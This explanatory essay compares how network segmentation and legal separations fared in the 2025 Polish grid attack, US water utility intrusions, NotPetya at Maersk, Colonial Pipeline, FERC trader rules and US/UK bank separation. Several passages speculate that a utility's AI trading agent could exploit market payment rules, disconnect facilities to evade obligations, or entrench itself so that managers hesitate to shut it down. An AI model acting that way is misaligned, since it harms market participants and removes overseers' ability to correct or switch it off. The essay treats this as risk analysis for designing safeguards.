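It took investigators more than three months to work out how the attackers had reached the second plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the route back to a wind farm:

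1. The attackers took over the farm's gateway, as at the other farms, and from there logged in to a cellular router.
2. The router had a SIM card for a private mobile data network, which the grid company used to communicate with its sites. The attackers sent their own traffic through the router into this network.
3. The private network let any device contact any other. From 18 December the attackers searched it and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default administrator password.
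4. That controller was also connected to the plant's control network, so they used it as their way in.

The serial link between the farm's equipment and the grid company met the company's requirements. Nobody had set requirements for the router's administration page, which an intruder could reach from the farm's network. The heating plant's main firewall also worked as intended. The attackers twice tried to log in to it from the inside and failed, but by then they no longer needed access to it.

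The attackers spent a week exploring the network. Early on 29 December they stopped several Siemens controllers and protected them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

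The staff did not know they had been attacked. They blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the attackers had damaged the controller they came in through.

CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach a control network through a private mobile network. It found that the setting that let devices contact each other was common in Poland, and thinks it is common elsewhere. Its main advice is to block devices on such networks from contacting each other unless they need to. It also advises plants to treat a private network they don't control as no more trustworthy than the internet, allow only approved connections from it and monitor the traffic.

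This is close to an approach called zero trust, in which every connection must be authorized, even one from inside a private network. Industrial plants often need extra equipment for this, because many older controllers cannot check who is sending a command. A gateway in front of them has to check instead, and at the wind farms the attackers controlled the gateway.

CERT Polska links the attack to the group Static Tundra because the attackers used some of the same hijacked servers and routers as the group. The Hacker News (2026) reports that others have connected Static Tundra to Russia's security service, the FSB. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. CERT Polska also saw similarities to tools used by Sandworm, which many researchers hold responsible for the Ukrainian attacks, but found them too general to establish whether Sandworm took part.

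### Water utilities and a small power plant in 2026

Some attacks in 2026 did not have to cross a boundary. In April, four US agencies warned that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting industrial controllers connected to the internet. EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, said that some water and wastewater systems had been disrupted. Virginia Department of Health (2026) passed the warning on to local utilities and listed limiting controllers' exposure to the public internet as the first step.

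In July, CISA observed attacks on more than 100 water and wastewater systems that were still exposed to the internet, with reports from at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The attackers most often reached a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, with no office network or buffer zone in front of it. Such a controller may be in a pumping station miles from the utility's other equipment, where a modem is the easiest way to check a tank remotely.

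As in Poland, the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed addresses to disconnect the equipment. Electrical Contractor quotes a CISA statement that this led to boil-water notices in Georgia and to "sustained manual operations". CPO Magazine reports that some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding, but that there was no contamination. CISA judged that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

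Manual operation helps only if operators know that something is wrong. In an advisory of 22 July, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered controllers' programs so that a system could become unsafe without alerting anybody. Operators would see normal displays, as they did at Natanz. Workers can see that a controller is locked and turn the valve by hand, but until somebody tests the water, they may not notice a controller that shows a normal level of chlorine while adding too much.

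Attribution is firmer for the earlier activity than for the July attacks. The April warning, backed by four agencies, named Iranian-affiliated attackers. National Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a special report issued with CISA, says only that the July attacks coincided with growing Iranian activity and that attribution awaited a federal investigation. CISA's later account did not discuss who was responsible, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, which cites a press report blaming a single Iranian state-sponsored group.

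Even less information is available about the British case. The Irish Times (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that a small power plant shut down for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack. *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*, an article by the security company LevelBlue, cites press descriptions of a gas-fired plant of about 15 megawatts that runs at times of high demand. The government confirmed an incident at a small generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk.

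The plant was apparently too small to fall under the rules that require important generators to report attacks. Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* points out that neither the government nor the National Cyber Security Centre has published how the attackers got in, which systems they reached or why the plant stopped. Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say whether the plant had a separate control network, or whether the attackers reached it. The shutdown does not show that they did, because a company may stop a plant as a precaution when only its office computers are affected.

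Press reports link the attack to Iran. Salivio writes in *Iranian-linked cyber attack exposes UK energy flaws* (2026) that the British government has attributed it to a state-aligned group, but no published official statement supports this. SecurityWeek notes that other newspapers largely relied on the Telegraph's account and that official sources had provided almost no information.

### What the boundaries bought

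| Attack | Boundary in the way | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Control network behind a password-protected VPN | Months of delay, which nobody used |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Not public | Unknown |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Separate safety controllers with a key switch | Extra work for the attackers, whose mistake led to their discovery |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Subnetworks behind one gateway | Little or nothing within each farm; the serial links may have protected the grid companies |
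| Larger Polish heating plant | VPN gateway and jump hosts | Some delay; other software detected and stopped the attack |
| Smaller Polish heating plant | Firewall, which the attackers went around | Up to 11 days of delay, again unused |
| US water utilities | Usually none | Nothing |
| British power plant | Unknown | Unknown |

Separation most often helped by delaying the attackers, but the delay was of little use unless someone acted on it. The intruders in Ukraine needed months to learn how three different control systems worked, and E-ISAC and SANS count the long preparation as a series of chances to detect the attack. At the smaller Polish plant, failed logins on the firewall began days before the sabotage. A utility that treated a failed login from inside its control network as an emergency might have caught the intruders.

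The boundaries that kept damage small usually relied on something an administrator could not change remotely. A serial link that carries only telecontrol messages limits an intruder even if he has every password at the farm. The key switch in Saudi Arabia could have limited the attackers in much the same way if someone had turned it back. Subnetworks behind a single gateway, however many there were, gave almost no protection once the attackers controlled the gateway.

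As with air gaps, few published reports cover attackers who gave up, so these cases probably make segmentation look worse than it is. It is also hard to credit any one defence for the heat staying on at the larger Polish plant. The attackers targeted data that day, although they had earlier explored the plant's industrial systems, and nobody knows whether they could have stopped the heat.

In Ukraine and at the smaller Polish plant, the outages were short mainly because staff worked breakers by hand or restored controllers from backups. Manual operation needs people who know the equipment, a way to reach them, and machinery that still works without its usual computers. The 2015 attackers targeted the telephones and converters that such a recovery depends on, and many of the Polish substations had no staff on site. Crews in Ukraine had to visit a few dozen substations. If attackers had opened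 breakers across the country, the same crews would have needed much longer, and some customers might have gone days without power in December.

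## Accounting and billing systems that stopped physical operations

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland reached the control equipment. Port terminals in 2017 and a fuel pipeline in 2021 stopped after attacks on office computers, although nobody reported that the attackers had operated a crane or a pump. Keeping finance separate from machinery therefore involves two problems. Someone on the business side may gain control of the equipment, or the equipment may be unable to run without the business systems. US energy regulators have a rule that covers part of the first problem.

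### The rule that separates grid staff from traders

A utility that owns transmission lines and also trades power could tell its own traders about planned repairs before their competitors heard of them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission and gas pipelines in the United States, tries to prevent this with its standards of conduct. FERC's *The Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers Include Three Primary Rules* lists them:

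- Under the independent functioning rule, employees who run transmission must work independently of employees who market power.
- Under the no-conduit rule, nobody may pass non-public transmission information to the marketing employees.
- Under the transparency rule, companies must publish certain information, which helps outsiders detect improper disclosures.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022) bars traders from doing transmission work, such as granting or refusing requests to use the lines, and bars grid staff from marketing electricity. Traders may enter the control centre only on the same terms as outside customers. The two groups can share a building, but the company must list the shared facilities on its website. When someone moves from one group to the other, the company must post a notice for 90 days.

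If someone tells the traders something they should not know, the company must usually publish it immediately. Competitors then have the same information, though a trader may already have used it. If the information is customers' private data or details of critical infrastructure, the company publishes only a notice that it was disclosed.

Grid staff and traders may legally exchange some information. Grid staff can discuss a trader's own request for transmission service, and a customer can agree in writing to let the traders see its data. The broadest exception covers information that staff need to keep the grid or power stations running, or that may affect which power stations run. The company must record these exchanges, keep the records for five years and show them to FERC on request. In an emergency, staff can write the record afterwards.

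Without this exception, the rule could endanger the power supply. For example, when a line fails, the people who schedule a nearby power station may need to know that the station has to reduce output. But a trader could also profit from knowing about the failure. Because the same fact has both uses, the rule relies on the record to discourage misuse. Similarly, in 2013 FERC let gas pipelines and electric utilities share non-public operating information with each other, provided they did not pass it to their marketing employees.

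The separation was once stricter. In 2003 FERC extended it to a broad group of related companies called energy affiliates. Companies found this hard to implement, and a court struck the extension down for the gas industry. FERC's *Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers* (2008) then refocused the rules on the areas with the greatest potential for abuse. According to *Employee Function Replaces Corporate Separation as Cornerstone of FERC's New Standards*, by the law firm Bracewell, the 2008 rules separate employees by the work they do and no longer require separate companies.

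### Penalties and self-reports

The standards or similar codes appear in the entries for seven settlements between 2007 and 2012 on FERC's public list of penalties. In the largest settlement, PacifiCorp paid $10 million, and its trading side refunded $86.5 million to its transmission side. FERC found that the company had shared non-public transmission information and given its traders other preferential treatment, and that the traders had misused transmission service.

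Cleco, a Louisiana utility group, paid $2 million the same year. FERC found that it had broken a 2003 settlement with the agency by sharing nine employees and prohibited market information between its companies. Alliance Pipeline paid $500,000 in 2012 for using its parent company to pass information to an affiliate, which the no-conduit rule forbids.

FERC's descriptions of later penalties do not mention the standards. Companies may have become better at following them, but breaches have not stopped. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) says that companies reported their own violations of the standards and that FERC closed some of those cases without action. Across all subjects, FERC closed 163 self-reports this way during the year. These figures don't measure unreported breaches, because a spoken remark leaves no record unless somebody makes one.

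### The trading agent under these rules

The utility whose AI agent trades its electricity would probably fall under the standards, but the AI agent might not. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a marketing employee as an employee, contractor, consultant or agent who "actively and personally" does marketing work day to day. "Agent" here most naturally means a person acting for the company, not software. The utility would still take a legal risk by giving its software the repair schedule, because the traders who supervise the software are covered and could see the schedule or profit from it.

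The standards would be harder to apply to one AI system that worked for both the control room and the traders. The system could learn of a repair while working for the control room and use that knowledge in trading, without anyone passing a message. The duties to publish improper disclosures and record permitted ones depend on somebody noticing that information has moved. To keep the barrier, the utility would need separate copies of the system, with no shared memory or files.

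The standards also leave a gap by separating trading from transmission but not from generation. The same person or software may therefore bid a power station's output into the market and decide how the station runs. Other rules have to deal with misuse of that position. In April 2026, FERC approved a settlement in which the energy company Terra-Gen paid a $4.95 million penalty. Investigators had examined whether it avoided unwanted obligations to reduce output by disconnecting two facilities from an automatic control signal or by claiming unjustified outages. Terra-Gen admitted breaking market rules, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation. An AI agent that controlled both the bids and the connection to that signal could disconnect a facility to avoid such obligations.

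Traders can also affect the grid without touching any equipment. In 2019 FERC found that the trading company Vitol had sold power at a loss in California to remove congestion that it expected would lose it money on a separate financial contract. Vitol and one of its traders paid $2.3 million in a 2024 settlement without admitting or denying the violation. Grid operators use bids to help decide which power stations run, so bids are a legitimate way for the business side to influence physical equipment, and a firewall can't block them without closing the market.

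FERC looks for this kind of abuse in market data. In fiscal 2025, its staff carried out 1,920 reviews of electricity trading, identified 36 instances that needed further analysis and referred 10 matters to investigators. But an investigation comes after the trades, and the Terra-Gen settlement came four years after the conduct ended.

### NotPetya and Maersk's port terminals

On 27 June 2017, attackers spread destructive malware, now known as NotPetya, through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program that businesses use for accounting and tax returns. They had broken into the systems of the small company that made M.E.Doc. Customers had let the program install updates on their computers, so the attackers did not have to break into each customer's systems separately.

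NotPetya then spread through each victim's network by exploiting a flaw in Windows, using a technique leaked from the US National Security Agency, and by using passwords it collected from the memory of infected computers. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw in March, but the malware could still use a stolen administrator password to enter a computer that had the fix. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data.

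In a 2018 article for Wired, Andy Greenberg reconstructed the NotPetya attack on the Danish shipping company Maersk. A finance executive in Odessa had asked IT staff to install M.E.Doc on a single computer, and that let NotPetya into the company's worldwide network. The attack badly affected 17 of the 76 port terminals that Maersk's terminal business ran, including sites in New Jersey, Rotterdam and near Mumbai. Trucks queued outside because the gates could not process them.

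NotPetya attacked Windows computers and contained no code designed to operate cranes. Maersk's ships kept sailing and their computers were not infected, but the malware had erased terminal systems that received the ships' loading lists. Crane drivers could still lift containers, but a port cannot run for long without knowing what is in each container and where it should go. Maersk's main booking website was also down, and staff took orders through personal email accounts, WhatsApp and spreadsheets.

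To rebuild its network, Maersk needed a copy of its domain controller, the server that checks who each user is and what that user may open. It had about 150 of them around the world, each sharing its data with the others. If one failed, the rest could replace it, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. In this common-cause failure, NotPetya erased every copy the staff could find except one in Ghana, which survived only because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived.

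The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to Maersk's recovery centre in England. An employee therefore flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said volume had fallen by only 20% in that time because staff worked by hand. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, though several employees told Greenberg they thought the real figure was higher. The White House estimated the damage to all victims at about $10 billion. The United States and several allies blamed the Russian military.

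Segmentation might have confined the malware to one office. According to Greenberg, security staff had warned Maersk that its network was not segmented enough. Managers approved an upgrade but did not tie senior IT managers' bonuses to it, and it made little progress. Even with better segmentation, the terminals would have needed the loading lists, and losing the systems that handled them would have caused trouble at the gates.

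### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the New York area and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In late April 2021, criminals using ransomware from a group called DarkSide entered its office network through an old VPN account that the company no longer meant to use. The account required only a password. Mandiant, which investigated, found the password in a collection of leaked passwords but could not establish how the attackers had obtained it.

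Joseph Blount, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, described the shutdown to a US Senate committee in June 2021. An employee found a ransom note on an office system at about 5 a.m. on 7 May and told the control centre, where a supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop. All 5,500 miles were shut down by 6:10 a.m. The company paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin for a tool to unlock its files, and the US government later recovered about half the money.

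The main lines stayed closed for about five days, until the evening of 12 May, although Colonial ran some shorter sections by hand. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and at one point well over half the petrol stations in North Carolina had run out. The average US price rose above $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. American Airlines added refuelling stops to two long flights from Charlotte. Shortages continued after the restart because fuel moves slowly through the pipeline and stations had to refill their tanks.

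Panic buying made the shortage worse and emptied stations in parts of Florida that get most of their fuel by sea, so the shutdown affected places that did not depend on the pipeline.

### Two accounts of the shutdown

Blount testified that the company stopped the pipeline to contain the attack. Staff did not know how far the intruders had got and wanted to keep the malware out of the pipeline's operational technology, if it was not already there. In an 11 May advisory, CISA and the FBI said they had no indication that the ransomware had directly affected the control systems. They added that the company had disconnected some of those systems as a precaution.

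CNN reported another explanation while the pipeline was still closed. People briefed on the matter said that the attack had disabled the billing system and that the company was worried it wouldn't be able to work out what customers owed. Colonial mostly carries other companies' fuel, in batches sent one after another through the same pipe. It needs accurate records to bill for deliveries and to know whose fuel has arrived and where it should go.

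The timing favours Blount's account of the initial decision. The supervisor gave the order within about an hour of the discovery, when the company could hardly have worked out how losing its billing system would affect it. Blount testified under oath, whereas CNN's sources were anonymous. But he had a reason to stress safety, since customers queuing for petrol would have been less forgiving if the company had stopped the pipeline over billing. The accounts could both be true if fear of the malware stopped the pipeline and the missing records helped keep it closed.

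Preparation may also have affected how long the shutdown lasted. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million against Colonial. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually, and that this had contributed to the disruption.

If the containment account is right, Colonial stopped the pipeline partly because it could not quickly tell whether its barrier had held. The control systems may have been untouched, and a supervisor who could have confirmed that within minutes would have had less reason to stop the fuel. A company therefore needs both segmentation and a fast way to check that it has held.

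### Commands and dependence

Firewalls and air gaps can block commands from one side of a barrier to equipment on the other, but they do not remove the equipment's dependence on things it cannot run for long without, such as a loading list, a delivery record or a payment from the other side. For example, a data diode that only lets meter readings out to the billing office would keep an intruder in that office from opening a valve. But if the plant has to stop when billing stops, the intruder can still shut it down by erasing the billing records.

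Engineers can look for a path for commands by giving a tester access to an office computer and seeing what equipment the tester can reach. That test could miss a plant's dependence on its office systems, which the company can look for by switching those systems off for a day and seeing what stops working.

An intruder usually gets less control by disabling a system that physical operations depend on than by reaching one that can send commands to the equipment. Someone who disables a billing system can stop deliveries, but cannot choose which valve to open or raise the pressure in a pipe. Stopping something valuable can still be enough to extract concessions, as when Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers $4.4 million even though they had not operated any valves.

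The trading agent could gain influence in this way without breaking any rule. The utility might come to rely on it to submit bids and schedule the power stations, and the staff who used to do this might leave. Managers would then hesitate to switch the agent off, even if engineers had kept the control network perfectly isolated, because working power stations might have no schedule the next morning. If the agent were misaligned, this reliance would protect it from being shut down more than any hacking skill would.

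Companies can reduce a dependence by keeping another way to do the work. A port can store recent loading lists where the office network can't erase them, and a pipeline can agree with its customers to deliver first and bill them later. The utility can keep people who know how to submit bids, and have them do it regularly. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so companies are tempted to drop them.

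### The pipeline security directives

Before the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) cybersecurity guidelines for US pipeline companies were largely voluntary. In May 2021, TSA ordered the operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. A second directive, in July, required specific protections and a recovery plan.

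Operators complained that the second directive was too prescriptive for their equipment. In July 2022 TSA replaced many of the directive's detailed instructions with results that each company had to achieve through a plan the agency approved. Companies must divide their networks so that operational technology can keep working safely if an attacker compromises the office systems, and vice versa. They must also control access, monitor their systems and fix known flaws.

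The 2022 version covers dependence as well as commands, because it requires operators to identify how their office and control systems rely on each other. An operator whose pipeline could not deliver fuel without its billing system would have to list that dependence. Listing the dependence doesn't remove it, though, and the operator could still decide that running without billing was too expensive.

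TSA issued the directives as temporary orders and renewed them each year through 2024. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation that would keep much of their approach and extend it to many railways. Without a permanent regulation, the requirements lapse if TSA stops renewing them.

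## The legal separation of banks from commerce

Banks have tested legal barriers for about ninety years, mostly without breaking the law. A bank that wants to enter a forbidden business can ask its regulator to interpret the rule generously, rely on an exception, or lobby for a new law. Any of these can get the bank past the barrier, and unlike hacking, they usually leave a public record.

### What Congress separated in 1933 and 1956

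A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. An investment bank helps companies raise money by underwriting, which means buying their new shares or bonds and reselling them to investors. In the 1920s many large American banks did both, using affiliated companies for the securities business. After the 1929 crash and several waves of bank failures, a Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora found that banks had sent depositors who wanted impartial advice to these affiliates, which sold them securities that the affiliates owned and wanted to get rid of. Banks had also used the affiliates to speculate in the banks' own shares.

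Congress responded with four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, known together as the Glass-Steagall Act. Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* explains what each one did:

- Section 16 barred banks from underwriting or dealing in most securities, with exceptions such as US government bonds.
- Section 20 barred most banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities business.
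- Section 21 barred securities firms from taking deposits.
- Section 32 barred banks and securities firms from sharing directors.

Lawmakers feared that a bank would use its depositors' money and trust to gain an advantage in the securities markets, and then endanger the deposits if its speculation failed. J.P. Morgan & Co., which had both taken deposits and dealt in securities, had to split. The bank kept the name, and some of the partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The law did not limit how large either firm could grow.

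In 1956 Congress was more concerned about companies that owned banks. Many states then restricted where a bank could open branches, and a holding company could get around this by buying several banks that were independent in name only. According to ProMarket's *Antimonopoly Banking After the New Deal* (2025), bank supervisors also worried that a holding company could hide risky assets from examiners by moving them back and forth between itself and its banks, or drain a bank's profits to pay its own shareholders. One company opponents had in mind was Transamerica, which controlled banks in five western states and also owned insurance and industrial businesses.

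The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 required a company that controlled two or more banks to register with the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and to give up most of its other businesses. The Act addressed the fear that a bank that owned a steelmaker could refuse to lend to rival steelmakers, or keep its own alive with cheap loans that no outsider would make. Transamerica had to choose between its banks and its insurance business, and it spun off the banks in 1958.

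### A limit that rose from 5% to 25%

Section 20 did not define "engaged principally". In 1987 the Fed decided that a bank's affiliate could underwrite and deal in securities forbidden to the bank itself, as long as this brought in no more than 5% of the affiliate's gross revenue. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in 1996.

The rest of the affiliate's revenue could come from securities that banks were free to handle, such as government bonds. An affiliate that earned $90 million from those could earn about $5 million from restricted securities under the 5% limit, $10 million under the 10% limit and $30 million under the 25% limit. A bank could raise these amounts without permission by moving more of its government bond business into the affiliate.

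The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* notes that the most active affiliates were close to the 10% limit, which could have held back their expansion into underwriting shares. After Congress failed to repeal Glass-Steagall, the Fed proposed easing some of the restrictions itself. By the time Congress acted in 1999, the Fed had approved at least 41 of these affiliates.

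Courts mostly accepted such decisions, partly because of a 1971 Supreme Court ruling against the banks' regulator. The regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had allowed national banks to offer something very like a mutual fund. The Court objected that the Comptroller had given no interpretation of Glass-Steagall, but said that courts should give great weight to a reasonable one. Regulators then began to write long legal justifications for their approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service. Judges asked whether the regulators' interpretation was reasonable, not whether it was the best reading of the law.

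In April 1998 the bank Citicorp and the financial group Travelers announced that they would merge. Travelers owned the securities firm Salomon Smith Barney and a large insurance business, most of which a bank holding company could not keep. However, the 1956 Act gave a new bank holding company two years to sell its forbidden businesses, and the Fed could extend this to five. The companies merged in October 1998 as Citigroup. Unless Congress changed the law in time, Citigroup would have to sell much of what it had just combined.

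In November 1999, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House. It repealed sections 20 and 32 of the Glass-Steagall Act, so one holding company could now own a bank, a securities firm and an insurer as separate subsidiaries. Sections 16 and 21 stayed in force, along with limits on transactions between a bank and its affiliates.

### Three openings into physical commodities

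The 1999 Act kept the general rule that a company which owns a bank may not also own, say, a car factory. But it contained three allowances that let banking groups deal in physical goods:

- Under the merchant banking power, a group could buy a non-financial company as an investment and hold it, usually for up to ten years, if it did not routinely manage the business.
- Under the complementary power, the Fed could approve a commercial activity that complemented a financial one. From 2003 it used this to let several banking groups trade physical commodities such as oil.
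- Under a grandfather clause, a firm that entered the regulated system after the Act passed could continue in commodities if it had already been in that business in the United States in September 1997.

The grandfather clause became much more important in September 2008, when Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies during the financial crisis. Until then, they had been investment banks not covered by the 1956 Act. Both had large commodity businesses, and the clause gave them grounds to keep activities that other banking groups could not start.

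### Goldman Sachs and the queue for aluminium

In February 2010 Goldman bought Metro International Trade Services, a Detroit warehouse company, under the merchant banking power. Metro stored aluminium for the London Metal Exchange (LME), whose prices are the reference for aluminium contracts worldwide. A buyer on the exchange gets a warrant, a document that confers ownership of specific metal in a specific warehouse. To take the metal away, the owner cancels the warrant, joins a queue for loading, and pays rent until the metal leaves.

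The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining banks' commodity businesses and published its report in November 2014. It drew on 90,000 pages of documents and 78 interviews and briefings, according to Fortune's *Senate probe says Goldman, other banks exploited commodity markets* (2014). The subcommittee found that the wait for aluminium from Metro's Detroit warehouses had grown from about 40 days to more than 600 after Goldman bought the company. Part of the reason was the way Metro dealt with an LME rule that set a minimum tonnage for a warehouse company to load out each day:

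1. Metro generally loaded out little more than the minimum, even as the queue grew.
2. It paid some large owners of aluminium to cancel their warrants, join the queue, and then store the same metal in another Metro warehouse.
3. Trucks carried the metal from one Metro building to another. This counted towards the daily minimum, although the metal was still in Metro's hands.
4. Other owners in the queue waited longer and paid more rent.

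The subcommittee identified six of these deals, which it called merry-go-round transactions.

A longer queue could raise the price manufacturers paid for aluminium, even if they never used a warehouse. In the United States, manufacturers pay the exchange price plus a regional premium for prompt delivery. If warehouse rent is 50 cents a tonne per day, a buyer who waits 600 days for metal from the exchange pays $300 a tonne in rent, so a producer who can deliver next week can charge a higher premium. The premium in the American Midwest more than tripled between 2010 and 2014. Manufacturers could use futures contracts to protect themselves against changes in the exchange price, but these did not cover the premium.

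Goldman also traded aluminium, and in 2012 it held about 1.5 million tonnes of the physical metal, worth more than $3 billion. A firm in this position could profit from knowing when the queue was about to lengthen, or from lengthening it. As an internal barrier, Goldman had policies that restricted the flow of Metro's confidential information to its traders. But Metro's board consisted of Goldman employees, and the subcommittee doubted that the policies were strong enough.

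Goldman denied manipulating the market. It said the queue existed because the owners of the metal had chosen to withdraw it, which Metro could not prevent. It also said that paying customers to store metal was normal in the industry. It pointed out that most aluminium goes from producers to manufacturers without entering an exchange warehouse. In 2013 it offered to swap available metal with any manufacturer stuck in the queue. It also argued that a lower exchange price could offset a higher premium, since the premium was only part of the price.

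Producers also charge the regional premium on direct deliveries, which weakens the point about them. An executive of Novelis, which makes rolled aluminium, told the senators that the queues had raised the company's costs. But the evidence that Goldman could influence a price on which it traded is stronger than the evidence that its traders tried to. Fortune reported that the subcommittee, though critical, offered no damning new details about the banks' activities.

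The restrictions on merchant banking did little to limit the damage. Goldman sold Metro in December 2014, a month after the report, although it could have kept the company for about another five years. From 2015 the LME addressed the queues directly by requiring warehouses with long queues to load out more metal than they took in.

The Fed began considering tighter limits on banks' physical commodities in January 2014. American Banker's *Big Banks Dangerously Exposed to Risks from Commodities Business* reports that banks, their trade groups and their law firms challenged the basis for such limits. In 2016 the Fed went further and recommended that Congress repeal both the merchant banking power and the grandfather clause, but Congress kept them.

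### JPMorgan's electricity bids

JPMorgan held the right to sell the output of several old gas-fired power stations in California, partly through contracts it acquired when it bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The stations were inefficient, so they would often have stood idle at ordinary market prices.

California's grid operator ran a daily auction for the next day's power. If it scheduled a station whose market revenue did not cover the cost of starting up and running at minimum output, it paid the owner the difference. Owners could register these costs at up to twice the estimated fuel cost. In one strategy, JPMorgan offered power at prices as low as minus $30 per megawatt-hour, which meant it was offering to pay to generate. The auction software therefore scheduled the stations, and JPMorgan collected payments based on the much higher registered costs.

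FERC, the US energy regulator, identified twelve such strategies in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. In July 2013 JPMorgan's energy unit agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. FERC had already barred the unit for six months from selling electricity at market prices, because the unit had given misleading information during the inquiry.

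For this, JPMorgan needed only the right to submit bids on behalf of some power stations, and people skilled at finding flaws in market rules. It did not need control of the grid or early news of outages, the kind of information that FERC's separation of traders from grid staff is meant to protect. Banks had developed that skill in financial markets, and it worked just as well in electricity markets. An AI agent that trades for profit could find the same kind of flaw by trying many bids and repeating the ones that made money, without being told to exploit the payment rule.

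### Britain's ring-fence

Britain introduced a weaker form of separation after the 2008 crisis. Parliament passed a law in 2013, which took full effect in January 2019, requiring the largest banking groups to put their core retail services, such as the deposits of households and small businesses, in a separate company with its own board. This ring-fenced bank may not do most kinds of trading and investment banking. The same parent can own both the ring-fenced bank and an investment bank, but the two must deal with each other as if they were unrelated. The aim is to keep payments and deposits working if the investment bank fails.

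In 2012, before the law passed, a parliamentary commission predicted that banks would test the ring-fence and lobby to weaken it. The commission asked Parliament to "electrify" the fence by giving the authorities the power to break up a group that tried to get round it. The law includes such a power, although few legal barriers carry a penalty for testing them.

At first the rules applied to groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted groups that concentrate on retail banking and do little investment banking. It proposed further changes in May 2026. HM Treasury's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* estimates that these changes could support up to £80 billion of extra finance for companies, and says that the key protections for depositors will not change.

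The main proposal is a Growth Allowance, which would let ring-fenced banks do a limited amount of otherwise forbidden business. According to Mondaq's *Mansion House 2026 Speech* (2026), the limit would be 10% of a bank's credit-risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Ring-fenced banks could also offer more products and deal with more kinds of customer. The government introduced a bill in the House of Lords in May and consulted until 8 September on the detailed rules that would follow it.

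Like the Fed's 5% limit of 1987, the allowance permits a small share of an otherwise forbidden activity, and officials can later raise the cap. The government also wants to move detail from legislation into the rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. That would make the ring-fence easier to loosen, though the PRA could also tighten it faster if it became worried about the banks.

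The PRA plans its own changes to the rules on services that the two sides share. One of its directors said the changes would cut banks' costs while keeping important protections for deposits, according to LBC's *Treasury launches reforms to ease ring-fencing rules on banks*. Sharing computer systems may save money, but a failure in those systems could stop both sides at once.

### Whether the banks rewrote their own rules

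One explanation for this history is that legal barriers fail because the firms they bind help to rewrite them. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Banks asked for many of the rulings that widened what Glass-Steagall allowed. Citicorp and Travelers merged first and relied on Congress to change the law. Robert Rubin, who had supported repeal as US Treasury secretary, left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October, shortly before the repeal bill passed. *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House* (Norman, 2026) reported that banks in Britain were calling for an overhaul of the ring-fence in the days before the chancellor's annual speech to the City of London.

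This evidence shows that banks wanted the changes and had access to the people who made them, but not that officials agreed for that reason. The barriers also lasted longer than one would expect if banks had controlled them. The ban on affiliation between banks and securities firms survived for 66 years, although the Fed had removed much of its effect by the end. Sections 16 and 21 are still in force. So is the general separation of banking from commerce, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* lists among the current goals of regulation.

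Congress sometimes tightened the rules, too. The 1956 Act applied only to companies that owned at least two banks, so firms formed holding companies that owned just one. Congress brought these under the Act in 1970. Other companies then bought "nonbank banks", which escaped the legal definition of a bank by taking deposits that customers could withdraw on demand or making commercial loans, but not both. Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* notes that Congress closed this loophole in 1987. Congress left an exception for industrial banks, a type of lender chartered by a few states, and BMW owns one in Utah. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 but withdrew in 2007 after strong opposition, much of it from banks.

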